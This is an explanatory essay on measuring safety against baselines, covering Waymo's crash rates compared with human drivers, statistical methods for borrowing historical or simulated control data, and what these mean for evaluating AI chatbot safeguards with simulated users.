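*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected if people had driven the same distance in the same areas.

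| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94% to 98%) |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84% to 97%) |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74% to 94%) |
| Injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36% to 58%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

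These intervals are based only on the crash counts, with the human rate taken as exact, so they leave out the uncertainty about unreported crashes, which matters more for the top row. If Waymo hadn't corrected the human rate for unreported injuries, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Some benefit remains under any plausible baseline. Even against the uncorrected national rate of 1.2 per million miles, which is much too low for these cities, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be about 45% lower.

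In *Rise of the machines*, an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion without estimating how many human crashes went unreported. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 22% were, or might have been, serious enough.

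By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, but that difference could be due to chance.

The reduction in San Francisco was much smaller, at 35%. Teoh and colleagues used a human crash rate for the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. That rate was 2.4 crashes per million miles, compared with 5.9 in Scanlon and colleagues' figures for San Francisco County. Compared with the county rate, Waymo's crash rate would be 73% lower.

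The mileage estimates can also be wrong. Police recorded almost the same number of crashes in Phoenix in 2024 as in 2023, but the official estimate of miles driven fell by 18%, so the human crash rate appeared to rise by 22%. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage, though their checks suggested that the drop made little difference to their conclusions.

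### Deaths

Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to be compared with human drivers on deaths alone. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would have been in only about one over that distance. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

At the national rate, human drivers would be in about five fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of showing that its fatal crash rate differs from the human one. The fleet would need about 1.45 billion miles, more than five times Waymo's total, if its true rate is half the human rate, and 340 million miles if it is a tenth.

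The 95% reduction in Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category is encouraging because the category includes deaths, but it can't show that deaths have fallen by the same proportion. A rare software fault at high speed might cause few injuries overall and still kill people.

Waymo's researchers have published fatal crash rates for human drivers ahead of the comparison. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers the 50 most populous US urban areas. Publishing the rates first is in line with the FDA's advice to choose an external control before seeing the results.

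### Replaying fatal crashes

Simulation can provide some evidence about deaths sooner. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replaced one of the drivers with the company's software, and reran each scene. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

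The human outcome in this comparison is real and the automated one is simulated, so the main risk of error is in e₁. Part of that risk comes from the other road user, who may behave differently once the software drives differently from the original driver. The simplest assumption is that the other road user repeats every movement from the real crash.

This assumption matters little if the software replaces a driver who ran a red light, because a car that stops at the light removes the conflict. It matters more when the software has to respond to someone else's mistake. If the software brakes early, a real oncoming driver might brake too, or swerve into the car's new path. The driver behind might fail to stop.

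Replaying human crashes also can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause. Suppose human drivers have 100 fatal crashes over some distance, and the software would avoid 82 of them but cause 30 new ones. Fatal crashes would fall by about half, but replaying only the original 100 would give an estimate of 82%.

Crashes on real roads provide a rough check on the simulation results. In simulation, the software did better when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict than when it replaced the other driver. On the road, Waymo's cars have also reduced the crashes they would start more than the crashes other drivers start. They hit vehicles in front 91% less often than human drivers do, but are hit from behind only 40% less often. Most of these crashes were minor, so they can't confirm the simulation's figures for fatal crashes.

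Some researchers simulate the human crashes as well. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) describes how they sample speeds and movements from data on real crashes, generate a large set of virtual ones, and run them with and without a safety system. It warns that crashes generated from recordings of everyday driving may differ greatly from real ones, which would make the baseline unrepresentative.

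### An attentive human as the baseline

The average human rate includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo also compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a simulated driver that is always sober and always watching the hazard.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how this baseline works. Researchers studied people whose eyes were on the road when a conflict began, and fitted a straight line to their response times:

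response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. Once NIEON responds, it brakes harder and harder up to a limit and can also steer away, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Waymo then compares how often NIEON and Waymo's software would each collide, and how often those collisions would injure someone.

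Changing a is like choosing a quicker or slower group of people. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels almost 7 metres in half a second, so a small change in a can determine whether NIEON hits a pedestrian. Waymo chooses the value of a according to the level of risk it considers acceptable, so the company sets the standard its own software has to meet.

The test covers only conflicts that another road user starts. If that road user follows a fixed path, both drivers face the same hazard, but a cyclist on a fixed path can't react when one driver brakes sooner. Chatbot tests have the same limitation when the user's messages are written in advance.

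NIEON can't easily provide a crash rate either, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive.

### Objections to the comparisons

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies of Waymo's safety. The company replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data. Teoh and colleagues' study is stronger evidence, but it still relied on Waymo's mileage figures and the company's descriptions of its crashes. Those descriptions can mislead. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them.

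Jang didn't need mileage data because the study compared the mix of crashes, not their rate. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. For crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. This fits the pattern in Waymo's own results, although the mix of crashes can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

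Waymo's good results may not apply to other companies. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and most of its rivals publish little or none. In San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise, which has since stopped operating driverless cars, crashed much more often.

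Critics also object to using the average driver as the baseline. Streetsblog (2026), a site that campaigns for safer streets, called the human standard "way too low". Waymo answers that the average driver is the right baseline for measuring its effect on current road safety. That is reasonable if robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers. But many passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, and there is little public data on how often ride-hail drivers crash.

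A better human baseline might not change the result much. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than drivers overall, and 86% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Empty cars are a more serious problem for comparisons of injuries. In almost half of Waymo's 64 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study, nobody was in the robotaxi. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes, and that empty cars explained about 42% of this gap. Waymo points out that airbags also go off in empty cars, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%. This shows that the benefit doesn't depend on having fewer people to injure.

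Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, so the crash rate measures the cars and the staff together. That is the right measure for a passenger, but it doesn't show how safe the software would be without the staff, or with fewer of them per car.

The software and the routes keep changing too. Waymo's totals combine many software versions, and the company says splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, we would expect about four in its first 3 million miles instead of two, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. Waymo relies on tests before release to catch such a problem.

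Researchers need new human baselines when self-driving cars take new routes. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues calculate human crash rates for freeways, which Waymo's main comparison leaves out. The present results also provide little evidence about driving in snow, since the cities in the comparison get hardly any.

### Why language models are harder to compare

Driving is still an easier case than most evaluations of language models. Researchers can count injuries and airbag deployments without first agreeing on what good driving is. They also know roughly how far the cars have travelled. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that without the distance, a larger number of crashes might mean only that a company has more cars on the road. Police have recorded human crashes for decades, so researchers can at least partly measure the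 errors in the human crash rate.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot harms distressed users usually has none of these advantages. Much of the harm happens after the conversation ends, and the company may never hear about it. Outsiders don't know how many distressed people use the chatbot or how often. No one keeps a record of what happens to similar people who don't use one.

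## Can a small real sample correct a large simulated or historical one?

Evaluators who can't run a full concurrent control group can often collect some real data, such as a few dozen distressed users who keep the old chatbot, or 200 customers who talk to a new booking agent. They can then analyze this sample together with historical, external or simulated data, which statisticians call borrowing. How much this helps depends mainly on how wrong the borrowed data are likely to be.

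### What are a thousand old cases worth?

Besides his six conditions for choosing historical controls, Pocock proposed a model for analysing them. As van Rosmalen, Dejardin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Including historical data in the analysis of clinical trials*, he treated the old controls as possibly biased, in an unknown direction:

historical average = true baseline + shift + chance error

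The shift is a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation d. If s² is the variance of the outcome from one person to the next, the chance error in an average of n old cases has variance s²/n, and the shift adds d². An average of m concurrent controls has variance s²/m. The old data are worth m concurrent controls when the two variances are equal, which gives

m = s²/(s²/n + d²)

Suppose that about 30% of untreated patients recover, so s² = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If researchers have n = 1,000 old cases and the typical shift d is 5 percentage points, then m = 0.21/(0.00021 + 0.0025), so the old cases are about as informative as 77 concurrent ones. Adding more old cases brings m closer to s²/d², which is 84, but never above it.

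| Old cases | Shift of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 84 | 46 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 677 | 344 | 77 | 21 |
| Unlimited | 2,100 | 525 | 84 | 21 |

The bottom row applies to simulated users, since an evaluator can generate as many as she likes. In the safeguard trial described earlier, 3% of distressed users came to harm without the safeguard, and each group needed about 3,800 people. If a simulator's estimate of that rate is typically off by 2 percentage points, even an unlimited number of simulated users provides only as much information about the rate as 73 real ones. Simulated users could replace half of the control group only if the typical error were 0.4 points or less.

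Van Rosmalen and colleagues note that researchers can't estimate d well from only one or a few historical trials, and that Pocock suggested choosing plausible values instead. With more trials, researchers can see how much the control groups differ from one another. In one example from *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials*, 930 controls from 11 fairly similar trials gave about as much information as 90 new patients would. In another, 363 controls from four trials that varied more gave about as much as 20 would.

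The same applies to simulators. Ten thousand conversations with one simulator on one kind of task provide no information about d until someone compares them with real ones, and that comparison gives only one example of the shift. An evaluator would need comparisons on several tasks or groups of users. The assumption that the shift averages zero is also doubtful here, because AI systems have usually done better with simulated users than with real people. If the evaluator knows the average shift, she can subtract it, and d then measures how much the shift varies around that average.

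Even a few dozen patients' worth of information can be useful in a small trial. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of the drug secukinumab for a chronic inflammatory disease. Researchers gave 24 patients the drug and only 6 a placebo, and drew on the placebo groups of eight earlier trials. This cut the cost and length of the trial and made recruitment easier.

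### What happens when the real data disagree?

Researchers can use concurrent controls to check whether the old data still fit. Suppose 300 of 1,000 old controls recovered, and the new trial has 100 concurrent controls. Three common methods use the two groups differently.

Test-then-pool begins with a significance test of whether the old and new groups differ. If the test finds a difference, the researchers discard the old data. Otherwise, they pool the two groups and give each old case the same weight as a new one. Chiam, König and Posch (2026), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, set the significance level for this test at 10%.

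The other two methods are Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible baseline is before the new data arrive, and updates it with the new data to get a posterior distribution. With a power prior, the analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For an outcome such as recovery, this counts each old case as a fraction of a case. A power of 0.077 would make the 1,000 old cases count as 77.

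A robust meta-analytic-predictive prior has two parts. The first uses a meta-analysis of the old trials to predict a likely range for the new control rate. The second treats every rate as equally likely. The analyst weights the second part by the probability that the old data don't apply, which Chiam and colleagues set at 10%. If the new data fall far outside the predicted range, the second part gains weight and the old data have less influence.

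The table shows the baseline that each method would estimate. Both Bayesian methods start with old data worth 77 cases.

| Recovered among 100 concurrent controls | Test-then-pool | Power prior | Robust prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 30.5% | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 45.3% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 59.6% |

With test-then-pool, the estimate jumps by almost 10 points when the observed rate rises from 35% to 40%. The power prior gives the old data the same weight however badly they conflict with the new. The robust prior almost ignores the old data at 60%, which protects the estimate well against a large conflict, but at 40% it gives nearly the same answer as the power prior, so it protects poorly against a moderate one.

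All three methods work less well when the real sample is small, which is when researchers most want to borrow data. With 30 concurrent controls instead of 100, test-then-pool would include the old data unless the two rates differed by about 14 percentage points.

Some methods let the new data determine how much the old data count. In *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, Bennett, White and colleagues (2021) weight the old data by the probability that the old and new rates are equal within a chosen margin. They compare the rates partway through the trial and assign fewer of the remaining patients to the control group if the rates are close. In simulations of survival data, van Rosmalen and colleagues got the best results from methods that estimate how much the trials differ, and found the meta-analytic approach the most promising.

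None of these methods can determine which old data are worth considering. For a leukaemia trial that began in 2006, van Rosmalen and colleagues looked at four earlier trials by the same organization. They rejected the two oldest, which began in 1987 and 1990, because supportive care had improved since then. A simple comparison of survival in the remaining control groups showed no significant difference, but one appeared after they adjusted for age.

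### Gains in power usually cost false positives

Researchers often borrow data to increase a trial's power, its chance of detecting a treatment that works. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) cites a result by Kopp-Schneider and colleagues that limits this gain. For many simple comparisons, statisticians already know the most powerful test that keeps false positives below a given rate, whatever the true baseline. So if borrowing makes researchers more likely to detect a real effect, it must also make them more likely to report a false one for at least some baselines.

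Suppose the researchers in the example above also have 100 treated patients, use the power prior, and declare success if the probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%. If the treatment does nothing and 30% of patients recover, as in the old data, the researchers will wrongly declare success a little under 2% of the time. If 40% now recover with or without treatment, that error rate rises to roughly 9%, because the old data pull the estimated baseline down to about 36%.

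*Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) found similar errors in a simulated trial with a target false-positive rate of 2.5%. Historical data suggested that the control group's median survival would be about 5 months. When the true median was 6.5 or 7.5 months, the false-positive rate rose above 10%, though a more robust version of the model was much less affected. When the true median was 3.5 months, the rate fell well below 2.5%.

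*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) tested fourteen methods in six case studies. It compared each method with an ordinary test with the same false positive rate, and almost all of the apparent gain in power disappeared. The largest remaining gain was about 5 percentage points, in one case study.

Kert Viele of the trial consultancy Berry Consultants defends borrowing in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*. He points out that the false-positive rate is highest at baselines the old data suggest are unlikely, and that borrowing can lower it when the old data fit well. His argument is sound if the old data do make those baselines unlikely. But two in five of Diehl and Perry's carefully matched cancer baselines were off by more than 10 points, so an analyst who assumes a typical shift of 2 points will often be wrong. A new simulator may have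 no record of past errors.

The theoretical limit is less strict in basket trials, which test one drug against several diseases. No single statistical test is best for every pattern of effects, so researchers can use borrowing to gain power for the patterns they consider most likely.

Choosing the historical data after seeing their results makes the problem worse. Chiam and colleagues give the example of three historical trials with response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Dropping the last lowers the average from 20% to 17.5%, which makes a new treatment look better. The remaining trials also agree more closely, so the analysis gives them more weight. In simulated trials of 60 patients, the more flexible ways of choosing among trials exaggerated the treatment's effect by 2 to 3 points under test-then-pool, even when the historical and new patients were comparable.

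### Controls from earlier in the same trial

In a platform trial, researchers test several treatments against a shared control group and add new treatments during the trial. For a treatment added late, the non-concurrent controls are the people who entered the control group before that treatment was added. They are usually a better match than patients from another study because, as Viele notes, they joined through the same process, but temporal drift remains the main risk.

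Suppose a developer tests safeguard A against no safeguard from January to June, and adds safeguard B in April.

| Users harmed | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 5% | 4% |
| Safeguard A | 4% | 3% |
| Safeguard B | | 3.5% |

If equal numbers of control users joined in each period, pooling them gives a baseline of 4.5%, so B appears to prevent harm to 1 user in 100. Compared with concurrent controls alone, it appears to prevent harm to only 1 in 200. But harm fell by 1 percentage point among both control users and users of A, which suggests a general trend. The developer can subtract 1 point from the earlier control rate and use all the control users. This works only if the trend affects every group equally. It could fail if, for example, a change to the model's general instructions in April made safeguard A more effective.

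*On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 regulatory guidelines that discussed external or historical controls. Thirty raised concerns about whether such controls are comparable, and 12 accepted them for rare diseases. Only four dealt specifically with platform trials.

AI evaluation is well suited to this design because new models arrive every few months and evaluators can keep the rest of the study the same. If the proposed continuous version of the Active Site trial included a few participants working without AI in each intake, these participants from earlier intakes would be non-concurrent controls for each new model.

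### The FDA's draft on Bayesian methods

The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) sets out the agency's view of borrowing. It describes two platform trials, for brain and pancreatic cancer, whose analysts proposed using non-concurrent controls with a model of changes over time. It also cites Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent bowel infection that the agency approved in 2022. The main analysis of Rebyota's final trial included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

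Drug companies normally have to show that a useless drug would pass a trial no more than 2.5% of the time. Under the draft, a company that borrows outside information can agree with the agency on a different standard, such as a high enough posterior probability that the drug works. If that probability is 98%, there is a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work, provided the prior was accurate.

In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (2026), Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call this "a major break from the past". They support the change because a false-positive rate assumes that the drug has no effect, and strong earlier evidence may already make that unlikely. They acknowledge the danger that companies will choose favourable priors, and recommend that companies state the prior clearly and that readers be able to see how much it influenced the result. Viele raises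 the further difficulty that different reviewers might demand different priors from two companies with similar evidence.

In the draft, the agency tries to limit this freedom. It recommends that companies choose their sources and methods in advance, as with external controls, consider unfavourable as well as favourable evidence, and simulate what would happen if the prior conflicted with the new data. It considers borrowing the results of randomized comparisons safer than borrowing historical control data alone. It also suggests reporting the prior's effective sample size, the number of patients the borrowed information is worth.

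The number of observations a prior is equivalent to depends on the formula used. Neuenschwander and colleagues examined one prior for which different formulas gave 33, 67 and 133 observations. They argue for the formula that gives 67, because under it 100 new observations raise the expected total by exactly 100.

An AI developer could follow similar rules and report that its simulated baseline counts as, say, 73 real users. Readers could then judge whether that weight was justified. But a posterior probability of 98% would mean little if nobody had compared the simulator with real users.

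### Predictions inside a randomized trial

Researchers can also use old data without letting them supply any of the baseline. They train a model on past patients and use it to predict how each new participant would do without the treatment. Some call this prediction the patient's "digital twin". They then randomize as usual and fit a regression:

outcome = a + effect × treated + b × predicted outcome + error

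Here, "treated" is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for the others. This method is called prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA. Patients with a poor predicted outcome are equally likely to be in either group, so prediction errors don't favour one over the other. If the model predicts that 5% of users will come to harm and the true figure is 3%, the constant a absorbs the difference. If the predictions are worthless, b is close to zero and the researchers have lost almost nothing.

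If a developer instead used the twins as the control group, the baseline would be 5%, and the safeguard would appear to prevent an extra 2 harmful outcomes per 100 users. This would badly overstate the safeguard's benefit, even though the same predictions do no harm in the first analysis.

If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the real outcomes, adjusting for them reduces the unexplained variance from s² to (1 − ρ²)s². At a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would have needed 400 patients needs about 300. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) contrasts this kind of adjustment, in which randomization protects the false-positive rate, with Bayesian borrowing, which relies on the old and new patients being alike.

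The protection weakens if researchers also borrow the historical relationship between predictions and outcomes. *Bayesian Prognostic Covariate Adjustment With Additive Mixture Priors* (2023) tested a Bayesian version that does this. In small trials, a mild or moderate change in prediction accuracy biased the estimated effect because the large historical dataset had too much influence. The bias was smaller in larger trials.

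### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator with no control group can still correct a simulation by running some of the same tasks with real people. Suppose a company tests its booking agent on 10,000 tasks with simulated customers, and the agent completes 77% of them. The company then chooses 200 of these tasks at random and gives them to real customers. On these 200, the agent succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 65% of the time with people. The corrected estimate is

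simulated mean on all tasks + average of (real − simulated) on the paired tasks = 77% + (65% − 78%) = 64%

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The correction is right on average even if the simulator is very inaccurate, because the 200 tasks are a random sample of the 10,000. This method measures the error, so it doesn't need an assumption about how large the error typically is, as Pocock's model does.

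Whether it also makes the estimate more precise depends on the simulator. With y for a real outcome and f for the simulated one, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

for N simulated tasks and n paired ones. (This treats the two sets as separate, which makes little difference when N is much larger than n.) If N is very large, only the second term matters. When real and simulated outcomes are equally variable, that term is 2(1 − ρ)s²/n. The real sample alone has variance s²/n, so the correction makes the estimate less precise whenever ρ is below 0.5.

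The evaluator can avoid this by giving the simulation a weight λ:

estimate = real mean on paired tasks + λ × (simulated mean on all tasks − simulated mean on paired tasks)

With λ = 1, this is the first formula again, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. For unlimited simulated tasks, the variance is

(s_y² − 2λρs_y s_f + λ²s_f²)/n

where s_y and s_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated outcomes. It is smallest when λ = ρs_y/s_f, and then equals (1 − ρ²)s_y²/n. The real sample is therefore worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times its actual size.

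| Correlation between real and simulated outcomes | Largest gain | 200 real tasks are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 220 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 267 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 392 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 1,053 |

### How large are the gains in practice?

The correlation in the formula is between one real outcome and the simulated outcome for the same task. Researchers often report correlations between averages, which tend to be higher because averaging removes chance variation. Dou and colleagues' best simulator reached 0.77 for maths tutoring, but they had grouped the ratings by assistant and type of task. If 0.77 also held for single conversations, adding simulated outcomes could reduce the number of real conversations needed by a factor of up to 2.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the cost of testing 18 assistants with real students would fall from $4,800 to $3,600 at best, before adding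 the cost of the simulations.

Chance also limits the correlation, however good the simulator is. Suppose the agent succeeds with 40% of customers on half of the tasks and with 80% on the other half. A simulator that predicted the exact success rate for every task still could not predict which customers the agent would succeed with. Its correlation with individual outcomes would be about 0.41, and the largest possible gain would be a factor of 1.2.

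The limit is more severe for rare harms. Suppose a model correctly divides distressed users into a tenth with a 12% risk of harm and the rest with a 2% risk. It would be very useful to a clinician, but its correlation with who actually comes to harm is only 0.18. Using it as a prognostic score would reduce the size of a 7,600-user trial by about 240 users.

A poor simulator adds almost nothing to a real sample. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, a paired sample would have removed the simulation's 26-point error, but simulated scores predicted human ones so poorly that the best weight for the simulation would have been close to zero.

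Correcting an automated judge is more promising, because the judge and the human experts rate the same conversations. The automated judge in the VERA-MH study scored 0.81 for agreement with clinicians. If its correlation with their ratings is also about 0.81, 200 conversations rated by clinicians, plus a very large number rated only by the judge, would be as informative as about 580 rated by clinicians. This would correct the judge's mistakes but not those of the simulated users.

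The method works for surveys too. A pollster could have a language model predict the answers of 20,000 people, interview a random 500 of them, and use the differences between their predicted and actual answers to correct the average. The interviews would keep the model's stereotypes from biasing the result, but the predictions would improve precision only if the model could tell which people would answer differently from others.

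### When the correction is wrong

The real sample has to represent the people the claim is about. In Seshadri and colleagues' customer-service study, the simulated success rate was about right for white speakers of Standard American English but not for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that recruited only from the first group would find its simulator needed almost no correction, and would overestimate the second group's success rate by 11 points. Recruiting more people from the first group would make the company more confident in its estimate without reducing that error.

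Selection bias is a serious obstacle for studies of people in crisis. Those who are well enough to join a study may talk to a chatbot differently from those who aren't, so a correction based on participants may not work for everyone else.

A correction for one arm may also be wrong for the other. In the earlier example of users who state their suicidal intentions outright, the simulated baseline was exactly right, but the simulation made the safeguard look twice as effective as it was. An evaluator with real data only for the baseline would find nothing to correct.

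A new model has no real users before its release, so developers are most likely to rely on a correction from an older model. We can roughly test such a correction with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, by dividing GPT-5.2's real rate by its simulated rate and multiplying GPT-5.4's simulated rate by the result. The rates below are bad replies per 100,000.

| | Harassment | Unsafe help with self-harm |
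|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, simulated | 37.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, real | 56.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, simulated | 36.5 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4, corrected | 54.4 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4, real | 63.4 | 3.7 |

The correction removes two-thirds of the error for harassment. For self-harm, it turns a forecast that was 1.5 times too high into one that is almost six times too high. Chance probably explains part of the self-harm result, since GPT-5.2's simulated rate is based on only two or three replies. But serious harms are usually rare, so corrections for them will often depend on a few cases.

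A developer can get a valid real sample by releasing the new model to a small random share of users and keeping the old model for the rest. The two groups would be concurrent controls for each other, and the developer could use simulated results to make the comparison more precise. But some people would be using the new model during the comparison, so the developer would first have to decide from simulations and older data that this limited release was safe enough.

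## How close must the match be for a given safety claim?

How accurate a simulation has to be depends on what the developer wants to claim. A simulator that gives a 6% rate of harm when the real rate is 3% can't predict how many people will be harmed, but it may still show which of two models is safer. The table lists five common safety claims, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Claim | What the simulation has to get right | Evidence that it does |
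|---|---|---|
| Model A is safer than model B | Its errors for the two models differ by less than the true gap | Real users produce the same ranking of several similar models |
| A harm will become rarer after the next release | The same, and any change in users is too small to cancel the improvement | Correct forecasts of both rises and falls in past releases |
| The harm affects 3 users in 100 | The rate itself | Past forecasts close to the real rates, or a correction from real users |
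| The safeguard has no important cost | The safeguard's effect, within a small margin | Simulated and real effects that agree within that margin for several safeguards |
| A catastrophe is very unlikely | Behaviour in situations that almost never arise | A huge number of realistic trials, or targeted tests plus a good estimate of how often the dangerous situations occur |

A simulator can be good enough for one claim and not for another. OpenAI's deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, but its forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were no better overall than using the old model's rates as the forecast.

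Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, similarly distinguish exploring ideas from confirming them. Better prompts and training can make simulated people realistic enough for exploration. For confirming an effect, they recommend a statistical correction based on human data, such as prediction-powered inference.

### Why matching levels does not validate effects

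Developers often check a simulator against real users who don't have the safeguard, since those are the only users they have data on. This tests the simulated baseline but not the simulated effect of the safeguard.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models predict the answers of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a randomized experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points, only slightly worse than those of two simple regression models, which were off by 23.0 and 23.7. But the language models' estimates of the average effects of the experiment's 11 interventions were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates.

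Random individual errors can easily hide a systematic one. If simulated people overreact to an intervention by 5 points, and this error is independent of the random errors, a typical individual error of 24 points grows only to about 24.5. Averaging over thousands of people cancels most of the random errors but leaves the overreaction in place.

Li and Ji also chose the prompt that best reproduced the control group's answers, as a developer without data on treated people would. For all three models, that prompt supplied examples from similar respondents. It made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which asked the models to reason through a psychological theory, made the estimates more accurate in 8 of 9 combinations, but the check against the control group didn't consistently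 favour it. Stronger models may estimate effects better, but a developer couldn't find that out from the control group alone.

### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Medicine has a long history of similar mistakes with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for outcomes patients care about, as blood pressure stands in for strokes. After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors wrongly expected drugs that suppress these beats to save lives.

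The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly giving patients whose irregular beats could be suppressed with a drug either that drug or a placebo. According to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide (8.3%) died within an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

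Irregular heartbeats helped predict which patients would die, but not what the drugs would do, because a drug can suppress the irregular beats and still harm the heart in another way. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a similar failure in severe sepsis, where the drug 546C88 helped more patients recover from shock within 72 hours but increased deaths.

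Researchers therefore look for two kinds of evidence, which *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* sets out. At the individual level, patients with better surrogate results should have better outcomes. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the outcome more. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports that bodies deciding which treatments to fund give most weight to trial-level evidence.

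Blood pressure passes this test. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which drugs that lowered blood pressure more also prevented more strokes, heart failure and deaths.

### Comparing effects across several safeguards

An AI developer can run the same kind of check on safeguards or model changes it has tested both in simulation and on real users. Suppose four safeguards reduce unsafe replies by 2, 4, 6 and 8 percentage points in simulation. If the real reductions are 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the simulation overstates the effects, but the developer can correct for this by halving its figures. If they are instead 3, 1, 4 and 2 points, the average real reduction is still 2.5 points, but the simulated figures don't help predict how well the next safeguard will work.

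Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out the statistics for changes to AI products. He tested the method on 183 changes to headlines from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline described its article, and the real outcome was how many readers clicked. Even after he corrected for measurement noise, differences in the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effects on clicks. This shows that a precise measurement can be almost useless for predicting a real effect. It doesn't show that evaluations generally fail, because clarity and clicks are different.

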